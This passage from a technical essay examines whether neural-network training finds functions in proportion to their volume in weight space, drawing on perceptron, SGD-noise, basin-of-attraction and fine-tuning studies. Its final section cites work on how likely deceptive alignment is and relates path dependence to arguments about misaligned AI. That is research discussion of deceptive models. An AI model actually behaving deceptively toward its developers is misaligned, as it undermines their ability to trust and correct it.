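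A rough calculation shows why. Take n = 10,000 and α = 0.3, so there are 3,000 weighted sums. Their typical size is 100, but a few dozen are so close to zero that flipping one weight might make them negative. On average, a flip violates about 19 constraints. If the violations are roughly independent, the chance that a flip violates none is about e^(−19), or 5 × 10^−9. Even with 10,000 weights to choose from, a typical solution almost certainly has no other solution one flip away.

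*Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares this landscape to a golf course, where nothing on the surrounding ground leads to a hole. Some fast algorithms still find solutions, though one would expect a search to fail. To explain their success, *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) used methods from statistical physics and proposed that rare regions packed with solutions exist alongside the isolated ones, and that simple learning rules end up in these regions.

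Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) have since proved parts of this picture in *Binary perceptron*. They call two solutions adjacent if they differ in one weight. They proved that, at low density, one connected cluster contains solutions that differ from each other in nearly every weight. They also gave an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in time proportional to n². It leaves most of the weights arbitrary at first, then sets the rest in blocks by majority vote among the least satisfied constraints.

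*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers algorithms whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. Such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If it solves the problem almost every time, the probability that its solution is isolated tends to zero.

Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved a stronger result for online algorithms, which fix the weights one at a time and never revise them. At every density, the probability that such an algorithm ends at an isolated solution tends to zero. When the algorithm chooses a weight, it can use the inputs that go with that weight and all earlier ones, but not the later ones. Two solutions with the same early weights can differ only in the last few, so neither is isolated.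 The early weights therefore allow at most one isolated solution, and to reach it the algorithm would have to choose every remaining sign correctly without the inputs still to come. The theorem applies to at least one method that works, an online algorithm that provably finds solutions for densities up to 0.327.

These results don't cover every efficient algorithm, and none is about gradient descent, which cannot work directly on weights restricted to −1 and 1. Isolated solutions of this kind also don't occur with continuous weights, because a small enough change to the weights normally leaves every label unchanged. The patterns and labels are random, so the theorems don't apply to generalisation. However, the 2015 work found that solutions in dense regions generalise better than typical ones, which might help explain why trained binary networks beat random sampling in the experiments of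 Pakman and colleagues.

Testing the defenders' reply on the perceptron gives a mixed result. If inputs can be any real numbers, each setting of the weights computes a different function. Every function then has the same volume, 2^−n, so the optimiser has no bias between individual functions to overcome.

However, the reply fails for classes of functions. Isolated solutions together have at least about e^(c√n) times the volume of all the others, and this ratio grows without limit. The algorithm of Abbe and colleagues still ends in the smaller class almost every time, so its distortion in favour of that class grows at least as fast. A search can therefore end in a class with far less total volume if the larger class consists of scattered points that the search cannot approach gradually.

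### Minima too sharp for the step size

Gradient descent itself has a limit that depends on its learning rate η. Near a minimum at θ = 0 with curvature h, the loss is approximately ½hθ² and its gradient is hθ, so one step gives

θ_new = θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh)θ

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if |1 − ηh| is below 1, which means h < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the curvature h must be below 20. At a curvature of 25, 1 − ηh is −1.5, so each step takes the weight to the other side of the minimum and 1.5 times as far from it. Gradient descent can't converge to this minimum unless it lands exactly on it.

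With many weights, the curvature in the sharpest direction must stay below 2/η. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) extends this condition to the connected sets of perfect fits found in overparameterised networks, where it applies only to directions leading out of the set. Infinitely small steps would remove the limit, so it comes from the algorithm and not from the loss.

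Volume depends on the curvature in all directions together, so it can be larger around a minimum where the step size prevents gradient descent from settling. For example, suppose a loss function of 100 weights has two minima. Minimum A has a curvature of 25 in one direction and 1 in the other 99, while minimum B has a curvature of 15 in every direction. The width of a low-loss region in a direction with curvature h is proportional to 1/√h, so the region around A has about 10^58 times the volume of the region around B. With a step size of η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at B but not at A.

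This example is about regions around single solutions, though, and other weight settings with lower curvature often compute the same function. Take a network with two weights that outputs abx, trained to output yx. Its loss is ½(ab − y)², and the largest curvature at any perfect fit is a² + b². For y = 8, the setting a = 8, b = 1 has a curvature of 65, but a = b = 2.83 computes the same function with a curvature of 16. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle at the first setting but can settle at the second, so it can still find the function. For y = 12, the smallest possible curvature is 24, so gradient descent with this learning rate can't settle on the function at all.

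Large networks often train at the edge of stability, where the largest curvature of the loss hovers around the stability limit of 2/η and η is the learning rate. In this regime, the loss rises on some steps but falls overall. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) recounts Cohen and colleagues' 2021 finding that full-batch gradient descent generally enters this regime.

Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, argue that training instability drives the weights towards flatter regions and improves generalisation. *Flatland* (2026) likewise describes large step sizes as a way to train faster and find flatter solutions, though training usually diverges if the steps are too large.

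It is less clear whether flatness causes better generalisation. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* points out that arbitrarily sharp solutions can generalise well. This fits the two-weight example, in which rescaling changes the curvature but not the function.

The defenders' usual reply cannot work here. If every setting for a function is too sharp, its optimiser probability is practically zero, however large its volume. The defenders can instead reply that a function with a large volume will usually have some sufficiently flat settings, and that flat regions tend to have more volume anyway. The limit on sharpness would then often strengthen the preference for large volumes. This is plausible, and it fits Mingard's observation that large learning rates exaggerate the differences in volume. But nobody has measured how many functions with a large volume the optimiser cannot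 reach at ordinary learning rates.

Random batches may also affect which minima training reaches. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) tested this on MNIST by saving a network at several points during an SGD run and continuing from each with full-batch gradient descent. Without the noise from random batches, each continuation descended into the valley the network was already in. Among switches made early in training, the later the switch, the flatter the valley and the better the network generalised. SGD had therefore moved the network out of the basin of attraction where full-batch descent would have kept it.

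In other settings, noise pushes SGD towards sharper minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable model in which SGD moves towards minima where the gradient fluctuates least between batches. If the labels for some outputs are noisier than for others, these minima can be arbitrarily sharp, even though much flatter ones fit equally well. Switching to full-batch descent stops the drift. The minimum SGD reaches therefore depends on how the noise is distributed across the outputs, which neither P_B nor curvature accounts for.

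### Noise that switches units off

Noise can also pull the weights towards sets that have zero volume. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies invariant sets, which SGD never leaves once it has entered them. In one kind, a hidden unit has zero incoming weights, zero bias and zero outgoing weights. If the unit's activation is zero at zero, as in tanh or ReLU units, the unit outputs zero, so its outgoing weights have no gradient. Its incoming weights and bias have no gradient either, because its outgoing weights are zero. The unit therefore stays off whichever batches SGD draws. In another kind, two units in a layer have identical weights, and they stay identical because they receive identical updates.

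Random weights practically never lie in such a set. In the network that Mingard and colleagues trained on digits, switching off one unit in the first hidden layer means setting its 784 incoming weights, one bias and 1,024 outgoing weights to exactly zero. This has probability zero under any continuous initialisation distribution.

Noise can push a weight toward zero even when its average over many runs grows. Suppose each step multiplies the weight by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average then grows by a factor of 1.05 per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.8, so after 50 of each it has shrunk by a factor of about 70,000. Nearly all runs approach zero, while rare runs with unusually many multiplications by 1.6 keep the average high.

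SGD behaves in a similar way when its noise is proportional to the weight. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at √μ and −√μ and a peak between them at zero. With noise of strength ζθ, the logarithm of a small positive weight changes at an average rate of

μ − ζ²/2

The slope of the loss contributes μ, which pushes the weight away from zero, and the noise contributes −ζ²/2. For μ = 1, weak noise leaves the weight near one of the two minima. Once ζ exceeds about 1.41, the weight collapses to zero and stays there, even though zero is a local maximum of the loss.

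In networks, the noise can prevent SGD from learning weak patterns in the data. For a two-layer linear network under simplifying assumptions, Chen and colleagues show that SGD doesn't learn a pattern whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and ζ = 2, this threshold is 0.2. This can improve generalisation, because weak patterns in the training data are often just noise. If the learning rate later drops, some of these patterns can begin to grow again, but this takes longer the closer the weights are to zero.

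Chen and colleagues found signs of the same process in large image classifiers. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, replacing ReLU with a smoother activation. In several layers, many units ended up with almost the same incoming and outgoing weights as other units. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units, although changes in batch size had no simple effect. Keeping the learning rate high after the training loss had levelled off reduced the number of distinct units further and gave better test accuracy once the rate dropped. Training longer at a high learning rate changes other things too, so this result suggests but doesn't establish that having fewer distinct units improves accuracy.

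Volume clearly fails here to predict which weights training finds, but it may still predict which function. A network with one unit switched off usually gives the same labels as a network with that unit nearly off, and the nearly off settings have volume. The string of labels can therefore have a large function volume even though training reaches it through a set of weights with zero volume. If simpler subnetworks tend to compute simpler functions, the noise and a strong simplicity bias may favour the same functions. Chen and colleagues counted distinct units and measured accuracy, so we don't know how large the distortion is for individual functions.

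### Noise that fades at degenerate points

Noise also varies with position, which can leave SGD stuck at degenerate points, where the gradient is zero and the loss has no curvature in at least one direction. Random sampling favours these points because they tend to have a lot of low-loss space around them. But the noise often fades in the flat directions, and SGD stops moving when there is neither noise nor slope. The online post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies this in models with one or two weights.

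A similar model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose its output is w₁w₂x and the correct output is always zero, but the labels contain random errors that average zero. The model is correct whenever either weight is zero, so the correct solutions form a cross, and the low-loss region is widest around the centre of the cross, (0, 0). As the amount of data grows, random weights that fit well are increasingly likely to lie near the centre.

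When SGD starts at (0, 1), the gradient on one example is proportional to the label error times (w₂, w₁) = (1, 0), so the noise pushes w₁ away from zero. Once w₁ isn't zero, reducing w₂ lowers the loss, so the weights zigzag towards the centre, as we would predict from volume.

If we square the product, so that the output is (w₁w₂)²x, the cross and the shape of the region around it stay the same. But the gradient for every example is now proportional to w₁w₂(w₂, w₁), which is zero at (0, 1), so SGD stays there. Random sampling with enough data still favours the centre.

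In the post's simulations, SGD moved along a line of perfect fits to the most degenerate point when the loss curved upwards across the line, but got stuck when the loss on the line had no curvature in any direction. In a model with one weight and two degenerate minima, no run that started near the less degenerate minimum reached the other. But when the less degenerate minimum had ordinary curvature and the learning rate was high enough, all the runs eventually reached the other.

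Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that for a broad class of continuous symmetries, gradient noise moves the weights along directions in which the loss stays constant. The weights end at a balance point that doesn't depend on where they started. SGD's distribution over weights can therefore differ greatly from that of random sampling, but moving along a symmetry of the architecture doesn't change the function the network computes.

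The defenders can say the same about the model with two weights. Every point on the cross computes the zero function, so the optimiser's distortion of that function is 1, however unevenly SGD visits the points. Degenerate points become a problem for the second premise only if different parts of a flat region give different labels on new data. This happens in large networks, where test loss varies within connected regions of low training loss, but the simulations in the post don't show how often SGD gets stuck in the wrong part.

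Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* accounts for both volume and these effects. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. With reasonable settings, if SGD reaches a locally steady distribution, that distribution is close to a tempered Bayesian posterior (one with its peaks made sharper or flatter), adjusted for how accessible each region is. Volume would still matter in this model, but two equally large regions could have very different probabilities if SGD can enter one more easily.

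## Why the neighbourhood of a solution does not measure its basin

Researchers can't directly check how closely training follows volume in a large network, because they can measure neither function volumes nor basin sizes. Random weights practically never fit the data, so sampling them doesn't reveal the volumes, and estimating basin sizes by repeating training a million times would take too much compute. For sphere packings, Suryadevara and colleagues measured single basins without counting how many random starting points led to each one. They used random walks that stay inside one basin, rerunning the energy minimisation at every step to check where it ended. This takes about a million steps, and for a network each step would need a full training run.

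Local volume is the size of the region around one trained weight setting in which loss or behaviour stays nearly the same. Researchers often use it as a guide to how likely training was to end there, although it is neither a function volume nor the size of a basin of attraction.

### Curvature at the solution

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, conjectured that networks generalise because good solutions have far larger basins of attraction than bad ones. They defined a solution's basin as the set of starting points from which continuous gradient descent converges to it. Because they could not measure a basin's size directly, they used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, instead.

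The eigenvalues of the Hessian, λ₁ to λ_n, are the curvatures of the loss in n perpendicular directions. At a distance x from the minimum in direction i, the loss has risen by about ½λᵢx², so it reaches a threshold T at a distance of √(2T/λᵢ). The region below the threshold is then an ellipsoid with volume

V = ω_n (2T)^(n/2) / √(λ₁λ₂…λ_n)

where ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of the Hessian.

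In a trained network, most eigenvalues are close to zero, and a single zero makes the formula infinite. Wu and colleagues avoided this by adding up only the logarithms of the k largest eigenvalues:

log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_k

A larger sum indicates a smaller volume. However, this leaves out the flattest directions, which are the ones in which the region extends farthest.

Ordinary training hardly ever produces bad solutions, so the researchers created some by training networks on correctly labelled images together with an "attack set" of wrongly labelled ones. A large network can fit both, so it classifies the training images perfectly but does badly on new ones. In a network with 3,781 weights, trained on 512 digits, the top eigenvalues of the Hessian were much larger at the bad solutions than at the good ones. The same pattern appeared in a network with about half a million weights,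 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, although only the overall size of the Hessian could be estimated there.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the Hessian gives only a rough estimate of a basin's volume and that a better measure would have to be non-local. They justified using it by saying that a large basin often comes with a flat valley around the solution. Their evidence that good solutions have large basins is simply that every run ended at a good solution, across four ways of drawing the starting weights with six runs each. This directly shows that the basins of good solutions contain most of the starting weights. They used the Hessian to explain why, but that explanation works only if flat valleys and large basins go together.

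### Measuring along random directions

Huang and colleagues avoided the assumption that the region is an ellipsoid. They moved away from the solution in a random direction φ and recorded the distance r(φ) at which the loss passed 0.1. The volume of the region is

V = ω_n · E[r(φ)^n]

where E is the average over all directions, which they estimated from 3,000 of them. The formula measures a star domain, a region in which a straight line from the solution to any point stays inside.

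They tested this on photographs of house numbers, producing bad solutions with a method similar to the attack set. A good solution classified 97.1% of new images correctly and a bad one 28.2%, though both fitted the training data perfectly. The regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. In a network with 270,000 weights, a radius only about 9% larger is enough to produce that difference, because 1.09 to the power of 270,000 is about 10^10,000.

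Huang and colleagues also used the idea to design a task that a network should fail. The network had to separate red points from blue ones, and the natural boundary was a circle between two rings of points. Training found the circle when the gap between the rings was wide. When the gap was very narrow, a slight change to the weights would have made the circle misclassify points, and training instead found irregular boundaries around individual red points. This fits their explanation, although they didn't measure any volumes in this experiment.

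The main problem with the formula is that rare directions can account for almost all of the volume. Suppose a region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction points partly along the short axes, so the distance to the edge is nearly always about 1.4. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of 3.2, so an estimate from a few thousand directions would be too small by about 350 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose showed that the error can reach millions of orders of magnitude in real networks. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so in practice the estimate is a lower bound.

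To reduce the error, they sampled flatter directions more often and corrected for this in the average. They also changed what the formula measures. They weighted the region by the initialisation distribution, which keeps its size finite even if some weights have no effect. They also replaced the loss with the KL divergence, a measure of how much the network's output probabilities differ from those of the original trained network.

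This is how Scherlis and Belrose arrived at the chance of about one in 10^360,000,000 for the language model Pythia 31M, with the limit set at a KL divergence of 0.01. That averages out to roughly one in 10^12 for each of the model's 31 million or so weights. A 32-bit number has only about 4 × 10^9 possible values, so the estimate is lower than the chance of reproducing the model exactly by drawing every weight uniformly from those values. One possible reason is that some trained weights are far larger than typical starting weights, and so very improbable under the initialisation distribution. The estimate could also be much too low, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

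Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one of which they had trained to do badly on held-out images. The bad one ended up with the smaller local volume, even when they measured behaviour only on training images, where the two networks performed equally well. But it had the larger local volume for much of training, until about 30,000 steps. They think that training it to do badly on held-out images at first just slowed its learning. Local volume generally shrinks as a network learns, so comparing networks at different stages of training can be misleading.

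### How fast the region shrinks

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, deals with models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Instead of the volume of the low-loss region, researchers in this field measure how fast the volume shrinks when the loss threshold is lowered. Let V(c) be the volume of the weights near a solution whose loss is less than c above the solution's own loss. For small c,

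V(c) ~ c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (it is unrelated to the eigenvalues of the Hessian). In an ordinary bowl with n weights, it is n/2. If the loss is flat in some directions, it is smaller. Three loss functions with two weights show the difference:

| Loss near the solution (0, 0) | V(c) is roughly proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | c | 1 |
| w₁² | c^(1/2) | 1/2 |
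| w₁²w₂² | c^(1/2) · log(1/c) | 1/2 |

Dividing c by 100 shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10. The logarithm in the third row comes from the centre of the cross, where the two lines of solutions meet. Hennick and De Baerdemacker give the general form, c^λ(−log c)^(m−1), where m is the multiplicity. They point out that one also has to choose how large an area around the solution to include.

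*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) derives an estimator of the local learning coefficient, λ, from the local free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the integral of e^(−NL) over the weights near the solution w*. Here L is the average loss over N training examples. For large N, the local free energy is approximately NL(w*) + λ log N, and this can be solved for λ. Computing the integral exactly isn't feasible, so practical versions sample nearby weights with noisy gradient steps.

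The coefficient describes how a volume changes, which doesn't determine how large it is. If V(c) is c² around one solution and 10^100 · c² around another, both have a coefficient of 2, but the second region is 10^100 times as large at every c. A solution with a smaller coefficient will have more volume once c is small enough, but perhaps not at the loss that training reaches. This is one reason Scherlis and Belrose measure V(c) itself. In their experiments, V(c) shrank about as fast as in an ordinary bowl, where the coefficient is n/2, whereas studies of the learning coefficient find lower values. They suggest that the KL divergence or the weighting by the initialisation distribution caused the difference.

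### Same function, different neighbourhoods

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the local volume without changing the network's function. Take a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 40 units, one output and no biases. Doubling the 31,360 weights in the first layer and halving the 40 in the second multiplies the ordinary volume of the neighbourhood by 2^31,320, or about 10^9,400. That is almost as large as the gap in volume Huang and colleagues found between good and bad solutions. They knew about the problem and normalised the weights before plotting the loss, but they left open how to define a volume that rescaling doesn't affect. Function volume is unaffected because it already includes all the rescaled settings of the weights.

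*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, from Louis's group at Oxford, compares the two kinds of measure experimentally. The researchers trained a small fully connected network on 500 digits and on 5,000 photographs of cars and cats, and a much larger network on the photographs. They used attack sets to get functions that fit the training data but generalise to different degrees. For each function they estimated log P(f) with the Gaussian process approximation. They also measured sharpness, how much the loss can rise within a small box around the weights.

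With plain SGD, log P(f) correlated closely with test accuracy, while flatness (the inverse of sharpness) correlated with it much more loosely. With Adam, or with an SGD variant designed to find flat regions, the correlation between flatness and test accuracy could break down, but the correlation for log P(f) barely changed. Flatness also kept increasing after the small network had fit the digits, even though its function no longer changed.

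When the researchers rescaled the layers of a trained network by a factor of 5.9, sharpness jumped but log P(f) was at first unchanged. On further training, the steep gradients briefly pushed the network off its perfect fit, but it soon returned to nearly the same function, and sharpness fell again. They concluded that rescaling had moved the weights to an "unnatural" part of the space. This supports Wu and colleagues' reply to the rescaling objection, which was that extreme rescalings rarely occur in practice because training starts with weights near zero and usually ends with fairly small ones. Local measures can then still be useful for comparing networks trained in the same way. In the seven-input network, flatness and P(f) correlated well among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often.

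These experiments show that function volume predicts test error better than flatness does. But many of the functions came from training on deliberately wrong labels, so the results don't show that volume predicts how often training finds each function.

Researchers at EleutherAI later used Scherlis and Belrose's estimator on networks with different depths, weight scales and activations. Earlier work had found that deeper networks and networks with larger starting weights compute more complex functions, so the researchers expected these networks to have smaller local volumes, but they didn't find this. They then trained the networks on modular addition, a task on which networks often grok. Networks with ReLU units and with GELU, a smoother alternative, had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks learned to generalise. The final volumes didn't correlate well with learning either.

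This result counts against using local volume to predict which architectures will learn a task. It is weaker evidence against the volume hypothesis, which compares different solutions within one architecture. Two architectures could have equally large neighbourhoods around their solutions but very different numbers of solutions, or different slopes leading to them.

### Basins whose volume is far from the solution

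Systems of coupled oscillators show how a measurement near a solution can miss most of its basin. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied a ring of n oscillators, which one can picture as clock hands that each turn towards their two neighbours:

dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

The angle of hand i is θᵢ. The system settles into a state in which the angle changes by equal steps from hand to hand and makes q full turns around the ring. If q is 0, all the hands point the same way. States with |q| below n/4 are stable, so many outcomes are possible.

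Earlier researchers disagreed about basin sizes. One group started the system from random angles, counted the outcomes and found sizes proportional to e^(−kq²), where k is a constant. Another group calculated the distance from each state to the nearest edge of its basin, treated the basin as a cube of that size, and got a volume proportional to (1 − 4|q|/n)^n, which is about e^(−4|q|) for large n.

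Zhang and Strogatz repeated the counting with 83 oscillators and up to ten million starts, and the results clearly supported the first formula. About one start in 3,000 leads to the q = 6 state. The cube formula predicts that this basin is about 10^12 times smaller than the one for q = 0. That is too small by nearly nine orders of magnitude, if not more. Cubes based on the distances at which lines in random directions first leave each basin together cover at most 10^−34 of the space.

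Nearly all of each basin lies in what Zhang and Strogatz call tentacles, long extensions that wind between other basins. A straight line from the solution leaves the basin but often re-enters it farther out, and measurements that stop at the first exit miss those parts. Counting how many random starts reach the solution avoids this problem. If each of N starts lands in the basin with probability p, the estimate of p has a relative error of about 1/√(pN), regardless of the number of dimensions.

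In this very regular system, both formulas put the basins in the same order, so the local measurement gives the correct ranking but not the correct ratios. Sphere packings are less regular, and Ashwin and colleagues found that the volume near a packing correlates only weakly with the chance of reaching it.

Groisman (2026), in *The Tentacles Landscape*, proved this picture for a modified ring. The pull between neighbours must keep increasing until they point in opposite directions, whereas the sine weakens after a quarter turn. With this change, the number of turns around the ring stays constant over time for almost every start. One can therefore read off which basin a start belongs to without simulating anything, and for large n the share of starts in the basin of state q is about

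√(6/(πn)) · e^(−6q²/n)

The distance formulas show how much of a basin a local measurement misses. With 1,000 oscillators, the largest ball around the q = 0 state that fits inside its basin has a radius of 2.2. A path in a random direction first leaves the basin at a distance of about 19. But almost all the starting points that lead to the state are about 57 from it. A straight path from the state to a random starting point, changing each oscillator's phase in the shorter direction, crosses about 250 boundaries between basins.

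### Stable states that random starts miss

A solution can also have a sizeable neighbourhood but practically no basin beyond it. In *Rare but stable*, Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026) studied "swarmalators", simulated particles that move around a ring and all influence one another. Each particle also has an internal phase, like the position of a clock hand. Besides the familiar outcomes, they found large families of stable states that a million random starts never reached, whatever the number of particles.

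In one family, the phase makes q full turns as one goes around the ring. These states survive random kicks to every position and phase, as long as the typical kick is below about

0.46 / √(q² + 1)

radians. For q = 2, this is 0.21 radians, or 12 degrees. After a larger kick, the particles don't return to the state. At the largest kicks, comparable to random starts, the chance of returning was practically zero, whereas a ring of oscillators still returned some of the time. Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues concluded that these basins are compact and have no tentacles. They think tentacles form when each unit interacts only with its neighbours.

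The special states are hard to reach because they lie in a large flat set of disordered states. For N particles, the whole space has 2N dimensions and the flat set has 2N − 4. Random starts end somewhere in this set, but almost never near a special state. The flat, connected regions of low loss in large networks resemble this set more than they resemble separate bowls. A network in such a region could also keep its behaviour under small changes to its weights even if training almost never finds it.

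### Optimisers that reach the wrong basin

Even an accurate map of the basins may not predict where an optimiser goes, as the comparison of FIRE with precise steepest descent showed. Suryadevara and colleagues also tested L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature to speed up descent. For 128 disks, they took two-dimensional slices of the space and recorded which packing each point led to. Neither FIRE nor L-BFGS reached the correct packing from any of the 640,000 points. Ordinary gradient descent with an adaptive step size did better at this size, but its accuracy also approached zero in larger systems unless the steps were small enough to make it very slow. FIRE and L-BFGS had similar problems with particles that attract each other at a distance.

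The optimisers were reliable only from starts close to a packing, and FIRE's errors began roughly where the tentacles do. FIRE and L-BFGS overestimated the volumes of the basins that Suryadevara and colleagues measured. Since all the basins together fill the space, the optimisers must have underestimated others. The researchers call this a "rich gets richer" effect, because their way of choosing basins favoured large ones. They also found that the precise basins have smooth boundaries, and that the optimisers had created the apparently fractal boundaries. They therefore advise caution about using fractal basins to explain the sensitivity of network training.

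The optimiser probability of a function depends only on where SGD ends, so none of this affects it. But it does matter for arguments that start from the shape of the loss. Wu and colleagues defined basins by continuous descent, but real training takes finite, noisy steps, so the basins in their argument may not be the ones that determine the result of training.

### How closely networks resemble these systems

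Zhang and Strogatz give a general reason to expect basins to reach far across the space, and part of it applies to networks. If every basin fits into a cube with sides 90% as long as those of the whole space, then filling a 1,000-dimensional space takes more than 10^45 basins. A system with fewer outcomes must therefore have some basins that extend farther.

The digit network of Mingard and colleagues has about 1.85 million weights but can produce at most 2^100 functions on the test images. Suppose the starting weights fill a cube and every run succeeds. Then at least one function's basin can't fit in a cube with sides shorter than 99.996% of the full length, so it stretches across almost the whole space of starting weights. This doesn't prove that the basin has tentacles, since it could be one broad region, and it doesn't constrain the basins of rare functions.

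The ring differs from a neural network in other ways. Each stable state of the ring is a single point, if we count states that differ only by turning all the hands together as one, whereas a function corresponds to a vast set of weight settings, many of them connected. The researchers drew the ring's starting angles from the whole space, but networks start from small weights, and very wide ones move only a short distance during training. Groisman's proof relies on a whole number that stays constant during the motion. Network training has no known equivalent that would identify the final function from the start, and Groisman lists the extension to systems without such a number as an open problem.

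Nobody has mapped the basins of attraction of functions in a large network, so we don't know whether local volume is as poor a guide there as it is in packings. Scherlis and Belrose suggest testing this more directly by measuring the region around a network's starting weights from which training leads to the same final behaviour. They think this may be feasible using the training Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes to the starting weights change the final ones. The region is part of the basin of attraction itself, but if the basin has tentacles, it could be a tiny part.

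## Path dependence, pretrained models and arguments about misaligned AI

Function volumes depend only on the architecture, the initialisation distribution and the data, so in principle we could calculate them before training starts. The function that training finds may also depend on what happens during training, such as the order of the batches or a temporary change to the loss. Path dependence is the degree to which such small changes during training affect the final function.

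*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes of path dependence. When path dependence is high, training runs can converge to very different models, so to predict the result we have to work out what the model learns first and what that makes easier to learn next. When it is low, similar training procedures converge to essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early in training. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, citing grokking and the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, but considered both extremes possible.

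Volume can be a good proxy even if different runs find different functions. If f1 has 88% of the volume among fitting weights and f2 has 12%, we should expect about 12 runs in 100 to end at f2. Volume then gives the right frequencies, although we can't use it to predict how a particular run will end. The assumption fails if a change in the training procedure changes the frequencies. Suppose f2 results from 12% of runs with one learning-rate schedule and from 60% with another. P_B is the same for both schedules, so it can match the frequency for at most one of them.

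Even when almost every random start leads to the same function, a small intervention can lead to a different one. Suppose only one run in 10^15 ends at f2. Since 10^−15 is about 2^−50, getting f2 on purpose takes about 50 bits of selection, as much as dictating the results of 50 coin tosses. Even a simple intervention can do this. In a demonstration on toy data, a wide two-layer ReLU network was trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, and then without the penalty. It learned a different boundary between the classes than a network that never had the penalty, and the boundary persisted for at least 5,000 steps.

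Some researchers wouldn't call this path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference to ordinary runs. In that case, volume could predict ordinary training well but still mislead a developer who adds a penalty or trains in several stages.

### Fine-tuned models with different strategies

Language models can generalise in different ways even when they score alike on ordinary tests. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a specific task, here deciding whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and their training differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer.

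"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for shared words would treat both as implied. Juneja and colleagues therefore also tested the copies on sentence pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

To compare two copies, they mixed the copies' weights in different proportions, which traces a straight line between them, and recorded the loss along the line. The copies fell into two groups. The loss mostly stayed low between copies in the same group, but rose higher partway along the line between copies in different groups. Each group occupies a "loss basin" in roughly the sense of Kwok and colleagues, which is neither a function volume nor a basin of attraction.

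| | Larger group (88 copies) | Smaller group (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ordinary new sentences | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on the misleading sentences | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group relied on shared words. The larger group used sentence structure more but made other mistakes, such as assuming that a sentence implies each of its grammatical parts. A copy's group predicted its accuracy on the misleading sentences well, but the sharpness of the loss around it predicted this poorly.

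Longer training doesn't always bring the groups together. On a related task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, some copies near the edge of the smaller group drifted towards the larger one late in training, while copies near the centre of the smaller group moved further in.

Twelve of the 100 runs ended in the smaller group, which puts the optimiser's probability of reaching it at roughly 6% to 20%. Nobody has estimated the group's volume, so we can't tell whether volume would have predicted that share. When Juneja and colleagues trained only the final layer first and then the whole network, the separation into groups largely disappeared. The architecture, data and pretrained weights were the same, so the change in training procedure made the difference. Its effect on behaviour was small, though: accuracy on the misleading sentences shifted only slightly.

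Other tasks and models showed less separation. On a grammar task, only one of 48 copies fell outside the main group, and it did best on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups and did better than BERT on the misleading sentences.

### Language models trained from different seeds

Researchers can measure variation in models trained from scratch by repeating a run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 language models with 14 to 410 million weights, using nine new seeds for each of five sizes. Training generally followed a very similar course, though some runs were outliers.

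Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models trained with different random seeds disagree about the next word. The models became more alike until about step 256, when their predictions reflected little more than how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context, and from about step 2,000 the larger ones slowly converged again. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, models ended up further apart than at the start, even though each model's predictions improved throughout training.

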